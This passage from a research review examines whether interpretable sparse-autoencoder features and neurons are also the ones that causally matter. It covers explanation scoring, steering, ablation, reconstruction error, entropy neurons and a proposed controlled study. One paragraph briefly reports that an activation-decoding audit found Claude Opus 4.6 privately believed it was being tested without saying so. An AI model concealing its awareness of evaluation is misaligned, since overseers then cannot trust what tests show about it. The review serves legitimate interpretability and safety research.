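where x₀ is the activation vector on one observed prompt and ζ is any vector at right angles to all the differences between observed activations. The added term is zero on every observed prompt, but it shifts the attribution of an edit by ū · ζ, where ū is the average edit. If any part of ū lies outside the directions in which the observed activations vary, the right choice of ζ can give the attribution any value, positive or negative.

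In their experiments, Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No evaluation group had more than 11 prompts, so the activations in a group varied in at most 10 directions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. A larger collection of prompts might cover more directions, so these small groups may exaggerate the problem. The proof also concerns only what researchers can learn from activation data. Anyone with access to the model's weights can compute the gradient, which supplies the missing information.

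### Three sources of error

To find out how wrong activation data can be in practice, Guo and colleagues used them to predict effects. For each feature, they fitted a linear probe, here a regression of the answer's log probability on how far the last token's activations point along the feature's decoder direction. The fitted slope gives a predicted change, ρ, for any edit. It differs from the gradient-based attribution, α, by exactly three terms:

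ρ − α = curvature + omitted variables − covariance

The curvature term, which they call the Stein residual, arises when the output doesn't follow a straight line. Suppose the output is 0 whenever an activation is near 0, and 1 whenever it is near 1. A regression across prompts gives a slope of 1, although a small change to the activation near either value leaves the output the same.

Omitting a variable from a probe can produce wrong predictions when two quantities always rise together but only one affects the answer. A probe fitted only to the other quantity predicts an effect of 1 per unit, but changing that quantity alone has no effect. The same error occurs when an ablation edits tokens that the probe leaves out.

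The covariance term affects ablation because ablation makes a larger edit where a feature fires more strongly. Suppose a feature fires on one prompt in ten, with an activation of 10, and each unit of activation changes the output by 1 on those prompts and by 0 on the rest. Multiplying the average activation (1) by the average sensitivity (0.1) gives an effect of 0.1, but the true average effect is 1. Steering avoids this error if it makes the same size of edit on every prompt.

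Across GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the median attribution was 2.8–4.6% of the effect the probe predicted for steering. The probe gave the right sign for only 17–35% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect, compared with 91–97% for the gradient. The probe scored below chance partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. It uses only the last token, so it predicts zero for any feature that fires only on earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no effect for about a third of the features, even though their attributions were not negligible.

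The choice of method also changed which features looked most useful. Among features selected by a statistical ranking, the one with the largest attribution had the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 comparisons. The top-ranked feature had the largest effect in three, and the feature with the steepest probe slope in one. Attribution has an advantage here because it estimates the effect. But in Gemma 2 2B, sets of features chosen by the statistical ranking had larger ablation effects than sets chosen by attribution, so activation data can also identify influential features.

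*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a related problem with statistical rankings. With every method tested, adding more of the top-ranked features did not steadily improve steering, and beyond some point weak or harmful features outweighed the useful ones.

### Confident explanations of neurons

These rankings are not explanation scores. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of explanations themselves, using those GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL's neurons. It drew 300 neurons at random from those whose explanations scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 then wrote new sentences containing words that fit each explanation.

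On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their explanations, and the explanations covered 50% of the words on which the neurons fired. For example, one neuron labeled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in a test sentence. Among these 300 neurons, those with higher explanation scores did not perform better on the new sentences (correlation −0.1 with F1). However, the explanation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect.

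The causal test used prompts whose answers depend on a concept, such as "The capital of Canada is". Huang and colleagues replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from a prompt about another country, then checked whether the answer changed to that country's capital. They selected neurons at random, by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, or by how selectively they fired on the concept's words in the test prompts.

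For most concepts, neurons selected by their explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Explanations about numbers did better than random selection, but still far worse than selection by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

The success of selection by activation suggests that a large part of the problem was that the labels described the neurons' firing poorly. If firing patterns had been unrelated to effects, neurons that tracked the concept would have done no better than random ones. However, selection by activation had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves. The experiment also provides little evidence about single neurons, because Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing just one neuron changed the answer.

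### Features tied to inputs or to outputs

SAE features offer a fairer test, since their labels usually fit better. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) compared the inputs that activate each feature with the output tokens it promotes. To find the promoted tokens, they used the logit lens, which converts a feature's decoder direction directly into logits, skipping the later layers. They kept the 20 tokens with the highest logits.

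The input score is the share of a feature's top-activating tokens that are among those 20. To get the output score, Arad and colleagues strongly amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens rose, with a small adjustment for its rank.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on "primary". Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

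In a random sample of 100 features per layer from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features in between tended to score low on both.

The input score does not measure legibility, so this doesn't show that legible features have weak effects. A feature that fires on every "Dr" and promotes surnames would have an input score of zero, although "Dr" describes its firing perfectly. Promoting the token a model has just read usually does little to help it predict the next one, so high scores on both measures should be uncommon. The output score can also miss effects that pass through later layers. The "primary" feature did change the output, but towards a word that often follows "primary" rather than "primary"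 itself.

The output score was still useful for choosing features to steer with. Without selection, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's set of 20. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4. Depth explains some of the improvement, since features from later layers averaged about 0.8 even without selection. Some of it also comes from using the same 20 tokens to select features and to judge the result.

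AxBench, a steering benchmark, is a more independent test. A language model judges whether a text contains the intended concept, follows the instructions and reads fluently. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier published scores for SAEs, but their own run without selection already scored higher than those earlier results. Compared with that run, selection raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (1.9 times as high) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (1.2 times as high).

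Results from steering may also not carry over to ablation. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small artificial model whose true features were known. In a good SAE, 2 of the 22 true features that closely matched a decoder direction had no ablation effect, because the matching SAE feature never fired when the true feature was present. In a poor SAE, 17 of 22 had no ablation effect.

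Some of these could still be used for steering. When two true features point in opposite directions, an SAE feature can lie along their shared line but fire for only one of them. Ablating the SAE feature then leaves the other true feature unchanged, but steering in the reverse direction affects it strongly. A steering effect therefore shows how pushing along a direction can change the model's behavior, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on the corresponding SAE feature.

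### Explanation scores and steering across 90 SAEs

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports the largest comparison of explanation scores with steering. The team trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity. They used SAEBench to score explanations for 1,000 features in each SAE, then steered with 100 of those features. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines a language model's ratings for the labelled concept, instruction-following and fluency.

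SAEs with higher average explanation scores tended to steer better. Kendall's rank correlation between explanation score and steering performance was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, about 65% of SAE pairs were in the same order on both measures.

This is evidence for a positive link, but it doesn't establish claim (a), that explanation scores rise with importance. The judge looks for the concept named in the feature's label, so a wrong label can lower both scores even if the feature has a large effect. The comparison is also between whole SAEs, so an SAE with better explanations on average could steer better even if its easiest features to explain had the weakest effects.

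Sparsity may also account for part of the correlation. Sparser SAEs may both get higher explanation scores and steer better, which would create a correlation across the full set. The correlation averaged 0.165 within groups of SAEs with similar sparsity, with an interval that included zero (−0.029 to 0.359). It was 0.543 among the sparsest SAEs, which have about 50 active features per token, and slightly but not significantly negative in the two densest groups.

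The team then selected features by their effect on the output, keeping those whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its top next token. Average steering scores rose from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B. The correlation between steering and explanation scores fell to 0.082, which was not significantly different from zero.

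They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the features that steer most effectively. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the steering scores covered only the selected features, while the explanation scores still covered each SAE as a whole. They also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best result, so luck may have affected the new ranking. A direct test would compare each selected feature's explanation score with how well that feature steers.

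Human ratings in *Sparse Feature Circuits* also suggest a positive link. People rated SAE features in circuits, which the researchers selected for their estimated effects on the output, as more interpretable than random SAE features. Activation strength could explain part of this difference too, because selecting for estimated effects also favours features that fire strongly on the relevant prompts.

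### Describing what a feature changes

Researchers can also write labels from a feature's effects on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) adds two such methods to the usual one, which uses the text that activates the feature most strongly. It tests descriptions against both a feature's inputs and its effects on the output. Combining all three methods worked best on both tests, so information about outputs also helped to describe inputs, which suggests that the two are often related. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones.

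Paulo and colleagues developed a way to score such labels, called intervention scoring. The model writes one text normally and another while the experimenters amplify a feature. A second language model then estimates how probable the feature's label, z, is after reading each text. The score is

S = E[log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | normal text)],

averaged over prompts. If the label has a probability of 0.02 after the steered text and 0.01 after the normal one, that prompt contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

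A strong enough intervention can make almost any feature easy to label, for instance by making the model repeat one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the interventions so that each changes the model's output distribution by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. Because the effects are equally large, intervention scores measure how easy an effect is to describe, not how important the feature is.

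In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. The "reputation" feature, whose input-based label was barely better than guessing, comes from this layer. As a check, the team also scored features from a randomly initialised SAE and labels assigned to the wrong features. Both sets of scores differed significantly from those of the real features with their own labels. The negative relation may not hold in earlier layers, because layer 32 is in the last third of the model. Arad and colleagues found that most features there promote tokens other than the ones they fire on.

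Some features may have no short output label either. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the logits changed. They distinguish features tied to fixed information, such as a city's country, from features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing a copying feature might lower the logit of "enlarged" in one prompt and of an unrelated word in another. The feature supports copying in both prompts, but a list of the tokens it promotes would change with the prompt.

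In three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, few features changed the logits in one consistent direction. The effects of features linked to copying and rule-following were mostly scattered. Features linked to factual attributes had more regular effects, but these usually spanned several directions. A feature can therefore have a clear input label and matter to the output, yet be unreliable for steering the model.

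### Features for translation and truthfulness

Two recent cases show how few candidates may have the expected effect. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that start a translation in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. Candidates had to fire often and strongly at key positions in translation prompts, and removing them had to shift the model's activations in a consistent direction. Coincidentally, the same number of features in each model, 22, passed these tests in all four language settings.

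Only one feature in each model then behaved like a translation switch. Doubling the Gemma 2 feature improved English-to-Chinese translation quality by 4.61 points, from a baseline of 63.33, and setting it to zero lowered quality by 5.85 points. Doubling it improved quality in all 23 settings tested. Doubling the Gemma 3 feature improved quality in 22 of 23, though not always significantly.

Most of the other features had small or inconsistent effects, but a few had large effects that didn't fit the role researchers had in mind. Removing one Gemma 3 feature lowered quality by 10.5 to 19.7 points, compared with 3.3 to 4.2 points for the apparent switch. Doubling it also lowered quality, so it doesn't simply promote translation. Ranking the features by ablation damage would have put this one first. As with features that rebuild massive activations, a large ablation effect was not evidence for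 the expected role.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that detects truth in the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The model judged statements true or false after being told to answer incorrectly. The probe's direction affected the model's answers, but most of the SAE features closest to that direction had little effect. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

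Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked highly only for alignment changed 6%, compared with 1% for random features. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues chose features using one half of the statements and tested them on the other.

Alignment doesn't measure whether a feature fires. When the team chose 16 features using both alignment and activations, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers. As in the neuron experiment by Huang and colleagues, information about when components fire helped identify those that affect the output.

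## What the labelled components leave out

Explanation scores and single-feature ablations cover only components that researchers have found. An SAE fails to reconstruct part of every activation, and it may have no feature for a rare concept. Other components fire and affect the output, but nobody has given them a useful label. All three gaps are relevant to claim (c), that a pattern among labelled components may not hold for the rest.

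### The part an SAE fails to reconstruct

Researchers call the unreconstructed part of an activation dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the matrix M that best predicts an SAE's error from the original activation x, and used it to split the error in two:

x − x̂ = Mx + n(x)

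Mx is the linear error, and the remainder, n(x), is the nonlinear error. An SAE that lacks a feature for some direction tends to produce linear error, because it misses the activation's component along that direction, which a matrix can extract. An SAE that has the right feature produces more nonlinear error if the feature fires when it shouldn't or doesn't fire when it should, because firing depends on a threshold.

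Engels and colleagues fitted M on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. In their headline result, M predicts about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. A separate probe predicted only the error's squared length and explained 70% to 95% of its variance (the headline figure is over 90%). Knowing how large the error will be on a token doesn't reveal what information the error contains.

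Larger SAEs poorly reconstructed the same tokens that smaller ones did. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed about constant as the dictionary grew, with the number of active features per token held fixed. If that trend continues, wider SAEs will keep reducing the linear error but barely reduce the nonlinear error.

The team compared the two parts by training a new SAE on each. The errors came from one Gemma 2 9B SAE in which the parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, and the SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59%. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 1,000 random features from each new SAE. Features learned from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher.

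The five-point gap is between two kinds of error, not between error and ordinary features, so it doesn't show that dark matter is hard to describe. The unexplained variance is better evidence, because even an SAE trained specifically on one part of the error left more than half of that part's variance without any feature to label.

Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on the SAE's reconstruction plus one part of the error and measured how much of the increase in loss this reversed. For example, if the reconstruction alone raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.4, and adding the linear error lowers it to 2.2, the linear error recovers 50% of the increase. Each part recovered roughly as much as its size would predict, though the linear error perhaps recovered slightly more.

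Dark matter is therefore important in the sense that leaving it out does harm, but it may not all consist of unlabelled mechanisms. Engels and colleagues suggest that the error has three sources: features the SAE hasn't learned, dense content that a few features can't express, and mistakes the SAE introduces. They think the nonlinear error comes mostly from these mistakes. If so, adding it back would partly undo what Li and Janson would call spoofing, the insertion of false information.

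The evidence for this account is mixed. In a simulation built from realistic SAE features, the method's estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the amount the researchers had added, but it did not work as expected on sums of random directions. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best feature activations cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so a weak encoder can't be the main cause of that error.

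### How much the error costs

An SAE can explain most of a layer's variance and still lose much of the information the model uses, even when no single direction dominates the layer. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting a leading SAE of the time into one layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate is informal and extrapolates from scaling curves, and Neel Nanda replied that the right curve is hard to find.

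Bushnaq's reasoning also applies to newer SAEs. Reducing a model's loss from 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more training than reducing it from 5.0 to 4.5, so the same increase in loss is more serious when the loss is low. But many papers report the share of loss recovered relative to zeroing the whole layer. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, an SAE raises it to 2.5, and zeroing the layer raises it to 12. The SAE has recovered 9.5 of the 10 units, or 95%, although an increase of 0.5 could undo most of the benefit of a long training run.

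The problem grows when researchers trace a circuit, a chain of components that produces a behaviour, because they need SAEs at several layers at once, and errors from one layer would affect the next. *Sparse Feature Circuits* avoids this by keeping each SAE's error as an extra node, so that the features and the error add up exactly to the original activation. An error node can have a large effect, but it has no label. If ten features accounted for 60% of the effect on an answer and the error nodes for 40%, a diagram of only the ten features could look like a complete explanation while leaving out the other 40% of the effect.

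Engels and colleagues wrote that circuit analysis relied on "large noise terms". They could predict up to about 10% of one SAE's total error from the outputs of SAEs earlier in the model. Using these predictions would attribute some of the unlabelled effect to labelled features, but most of the error would remain.

### Concepts too rare to get a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had features in their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features that fired most strongly on its last token, and had Claude write explanations of them. A person then judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. A borough feature that fired too weakly to reach the top five would have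 counted as missing.

They also examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts usually had features and rare ones usually didn't. A feature counted as live if it fired at least once in 10 million tokens. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens.

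Under that rule, rare concepts need very large dictionaries. The largest SAE had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but 65% of its features were dead, so it had only about 12 times as many live ones and a threshold about 12 times lower. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. A feature that fired that rarely would almost certainly have counted as dead in their sample. Corpus filters similarly exclude rare features from labelling.

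The averaging that makes rare features look unimportant also helps to keep them out of the dictionary. SAE training minimises average squared error, so a feature's benefit is the error it removes when it fires multiplied by how often it fires. A feature that removed 100 units of squared error each time but fired once in a billion tokens would reduce the average by only 0.0000001. Learning it would barely improve the SAE's training objective, even if the concept determined the model's answer whenever it appeared.

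A reconstruction can contain information about something even when the dictionary has no feature for it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with no feature for New York City. Two broader features, one for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State, could together identify the city. Each would have an accurate label, but a search for a New York City feature would find nothing, and ablating either one would also affect how the model represents other places.

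### SAEs trained for one domain

An alternative to a giant dictionary is to train a smaller one on text where the rare concepts are common. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related web text. They then fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model, on the retrieved text. The model predicted physics text better with this specialised SAE than with one fine-tuned on ordinary web text. The specialised SAE also covered more rare physics tokens. A token counted as covered if it was among the ten tokens that at least one feature promoted most. Coverage measures what features promote, so it doesn't show that a feature fires when the concept appears.

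Muhamed and colleagues then tested whether the added features were useful. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could identify the profession from gender alone. On a balanced set, its accuracy for the worst-performing combination of gender and profession was 24.4%. Ablating features that contributed to the gender cue raised this to 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. At the same activation threshold, the specialised SAEs had 908 active features and the general ones had 602. The added features accounted for some of the variance that the general SAEs had left in error nodes.

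Some of what looks like noise in a circuit can therefore be content that a better-targeted SAE would capture. The practical benefit was smaller than the accuracy gap suggests, because retraining the classifier after the ablations brought the two results to 89.0% and 89.5%. Gender isn't a rare concept, so the experiment tests coverage of one kind of text more than of rare ideas. The researchers chose features by their estimated effects, without needing to read labels.

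Better coverage did not automatically make features easier to describe. With the ordinary training loss, explanations of the specialised SAE's features scored no higher than the baseline's. Scores rose only when Muhamed and colleagues used a "tilted" loss that gives extra weight to the examples the SAE reconstructs worst:

L(t) = (1/t) log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(t × Lᵢ)]

Lᵢ is the loss on example i, N is the number of examples and t sets the tilt. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2. The tilted loss is about 2.43 when t = 1 and 2.93 when t = 10, and it approaches 3 as t grows. With a high tilt, an SAE therefore can't achieve a low tilted loss if it does badly on a few difficult examples.

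Muhamed and colleagues attribute the higher scores to broader features, which are easier to explain. Tilting therefore improved coverage of rare concepts partly by grouping them with others, which made control somewhat less precise. A high score for one of these features wouldn't mean that each rare concept had its own label.

### Active features that nobody has labelled

An SAE's features can also reconstruct an activation almost perfectly together, while the labelled ones account for much less of it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a 1,024-feature SAE on GPT-2 small's activations in the Mary-and-John task, taken from the last token at layer 9, shortly before the model names the recipient. Munigety picked fifteen features that fired much more strongly when a particular name was the correct answer than when it was the other name in the sentence. The whole SAE explained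 99.7% of the activations' variance, but these fifteen explained only 30.7%.

The 30.7% explained by the fifteen name features can't fairly be compared with the 84% explained by the ten strongest features on each prompt, because Munigety chose those ten afresh for every prompt while the name features stayed the same. Most of the name features should have been nearly inactive on any one prompt. The strongest single feature on each prompt explained 25%, so 30.7% may be a substantial share for features that mostly track one name each.

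Munigety also didn't try to interpret the other features. The prompts came from a template and differed only in their names, word order, places and objects, so all of the variance must reflect those details. Many of the remaining features might have simple labels such as "the place is a school". The result shows that a set of task labels can cover very little of an activation, but the rest may still be describable.

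Removing all fifteen features reduced the average logit gap between the right and wrong names from 3.71 to 3.33, and the right name still had the higher logit on 98.4% of prompts. Munigety takes this as a sign that the network has other ways of reaching the answer. But each feature mainly affects prompts about its own name, where removing it alone lowered the gap by an average of 0.67. So removing all fifteen probably removed only one or two features that were relevant to any given prompt.

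The choice of names also determined which features got labels. When Munigety tested eight new names, none of the ten most selective features was the strongest for any of them. One unlabelled feature was the strongest for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, another for Lucy and Emma, and a third for Peter and Paul. All three were already in the SAE, but the original search had missed them.

Among the ten most selective features, those with higher selectivity tended to have smaller ablation effects (correlation −0.56). For example, the feature for "Sid" had a selectivity ratio of 321 and lowered the logit gap by 0.34, while the one for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and lowered it by 1.16. With only ten features, a correlation of that size would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Selectivity is also a ratio, so it becomes very large when a feature hardly fires for the wrong role.

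### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some components matter because they change the model's confidence, whatever the text is about. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models. These neurons have large output weights but write almost entirely to directions that hardly affect the logits directly. Like some of the dense SAE features, they mainly shrink all the logits through the final rescaling.

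Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits of 10 and 8. The model gives the first a probability of 88%. If an entropy neuron halves both logits, that probability falls to 73%, but the first token is still the more likely one. The loss rises by 0.19 when the first token is correct and falls by 0.81 when the second is. If the more likely token is correct about 81% of the time, these changes cancel and the neuron's average effect on the loss is zero, even though it changes the probabilities every time.

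Stolfo and colleagues avoided this cancellation by averaging the absolute change in loss. They replaced each neuron's activation with its mean, first normally and then with the rescaling held fixed. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, fixing the rescaling made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part, and sometimes most, of the effect on loss. In GPT-2 Medium, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that ablating the three strongest entropy neurons changed the entropy of the predictions far more than the loss.

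One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small fired after "Mes", when the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability. The neuron made the error less severe by lowering the model's confidence. It also responded to repetition. When a random 100-token passage appeared a second time, the model's next-token predictions became very confident, and holding the neuron at its earlier average activation reduced their entropy by up to another 70%. Disabling the attention heads that detect repeated text greatly reduced the neuron's activation.

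A label such as "text that has appeared before" might describe this neuron fairly well, but an explainer given 32-token excerpts couldn't detect that the same words had appeared 100 tokens earlier. Stolfo and colleagues didn't score explanations for any of these neurons, so their work shows that a neuron can matter without having an obvious topic, but it doesn't show that such neurons score badly.

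Researchers have also found neurons that adjust each token's logit according to how common the token is. One in Pythia-410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. Its effect can be described simply as "favours rare tokens", but a list of the tokens it promotes most would probably look like an arbitrary collection of rare strings.

### How much is really beyond description

Work on newer models suggests that more neurons can be described than earlier studies implied. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B at the interpretability company Goodfire. The audits treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, around 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata blames much of the earlier confusion on weak tools. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic*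 seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool analysed only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes. Those activations may not matter much. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), reports Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9% in models that use a subset of their neurons for each token. By Bushnaq's reasoning, though, even a small rise in loss can represent a lot of training. The 2–4% of poles that nobody understands could also have an outsized effect, as entropy neurons do, and we can't rule that out by counting poles.

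### The move away from complete accounts

Two of the largest interpretability teams have stopped making a complete account of how models work their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems on the way to safe advanced AI. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

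Lindsey argues for the change mainly on the grounds that it is urgent. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading their text. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models have already behaved badly. The change is therefore weak evidence that much of a model is hard to label.

One alternative describes a whole activation without first dividing it into components. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. This approach leaves things out too. Munigety reports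 that the rebuilt activations explain 60–80% of the variance in the largest models, and that the descriptions include false claims about the input text at a rate that doesn't fall with training.

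## Controls that separate legibility from importance

Delisle and Tan came closest to directly testing whether legible features are also important. They scored and ablated features from the same SAEs, and used separate articles to write and test the explanations. But they didn't match the two groups of features on how often or how strongly they fired, and they used SAEs from only one random seed per model. Barez and colleagues treat human interpretability, causal validity and stability as separate dimensions of evaluation, each with its own tests. A study that could answer the question would measure all three on the same randomly drawn features.

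### The study, step by step

The researchers would first record how often each feature fires and the average length of the vector it adds when it fires. They would then group the SAE's features into cells by frequency and vector length, such as five bands of each, and draw the same number of features at random from each cell. Random sampling prevents anyone from picking the features that look clear, and sampling equally from each cell ensures that the sample includes enough of the few dominant features.

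For each cell, the researchers would also report how many features fired too rarely to score, then search other text for passages that activate them. Without that search, their result might hold only for features that are easy to find, as claim (c) suggests. They would weight each cell by the number of features in it to estimate figures for the whole SAE.

Each feature would then get two scores on the same test passages, one for its own explanation and one for an explanation borrowed from another feature in its cell. A clue in how the passages were built would raise both scores, so the difference between them measures what the explanation adds. In Chen's experiment with shuffled explanations, nearly all of the score depended on having the right explanation. Borrowing within a cell is a stricter test than shuffling across the whole SAE, because a vague label such as "common words" might fit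 many frequent features.

Chen adds that a score is evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that ignores explanations, and the score for a shuffled explanation does not beat that rule. The test passages should also begin with the model's usual start-of-text marker. When Chen recomputed activations on stored passages, the median correlation with the stored activations was 0.978 with the marker and 0.082 without it.

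One round of scoring would be too noisy. For detection scores in Pythia, van der Ben and colleagues found a reliability of only 0.178 between random draws of examples. If the errors in different draws are independent, the reliability of an average over k draws is

Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R),

where R is the reliability of a single draw. Ten draws would raise 0.178 to about 0.68. Even if legibility tracked importance perfectly, and importance were measured without error, the observed correlation would be about 0.42 with one draw and 0.83 with ten.

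The researchers would measure importance on passages from the same corpora that were not used for scoring. If they reused the scoring passages, one unusually clear and strong firing could raise both the score and the ablation effect. Using the same corpora keeps a feature's association with particular kinds of text the same in both measurements. For each feature, they would record the average rise in loss over all tokens, the average rise over only the tokens where it fires, and the length of the vector they removed.

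They would also exclude special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, when averaging effects, although these tokens must stay in the model's input. Noël found that including the first position lowered the share of variance explained by one public SAE from 0.863 to −3.5, which is far worse than always predicting the average activation.

The researchers would mainly compare the interpretability scores of important and unimportant features in the same cell. This would test claim (b), that firing frequency and activation size account for the relation between score and importance. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the researchers could shuffle the importance values among the features in each cell thousands of times and recalculate the difference each time.

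*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why such checks are needed. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. A study with 25 cells, several layers and several measures of importance could make the same mistake, so researchers should choose their main comparison before seeing the results.

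When ablating one feature has too small an effect to measure, researchers need to remove a group. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control in which researchers add random features to a comparison group until removing them would take away a vector about as long as the one removed with the target group. This separates the effect of which features are removed from the effect of how much is removed.

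### Repeating it with other SAEs and texts

A relation found in one SAE might depend on that SAE's random seed. Repeating the study with other seeds tests this, but it can be hard to tell whether two SAEs have found the same feature. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested pairs of features from SAEs trained on two image models. Li paired the features by decoder direction, ablated each one separately and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

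Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the pairs. Similar directions are therefore not enough to establish that two features have the same effect. Li also gives a cheaper test, which compares what the two features add to the layer where they are ablated:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

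Here c is the cosine similarity of the two features' directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. If two features have the same direction and overall activation size (c = r = 1) but their activations have a similarity of only 0.8, the error is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, above Li's limit of 0.25. On the first set of test images, this rule wrongly predicted the result of the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting.

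The researchers would also need to measure each matched pair on the same tokens. Noël trained six SAEs for Gemma 2 2B from the same starting point and measured features on the tokens where they were strongest in each SAE. Disagreement between the SAEs about particular features seemed to account for 7.6% of the variance in ablation effects. Using the same tokens for all six reduced that share to about zero. In Gemma 3 1B, the share fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, although another way of choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3%.

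The study should also include different types of SAE, because *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* found larger differences in ablation effects between families of SAEs than between model sizes within a family. Repeating the study on several corpora would test whether the result depends on the kind of text. Each corpus needs to be large enough, since Noël reports that every proposed mechanism that held up on 96 sequences failed on 384, although each had been statistically significant.

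### A worked example

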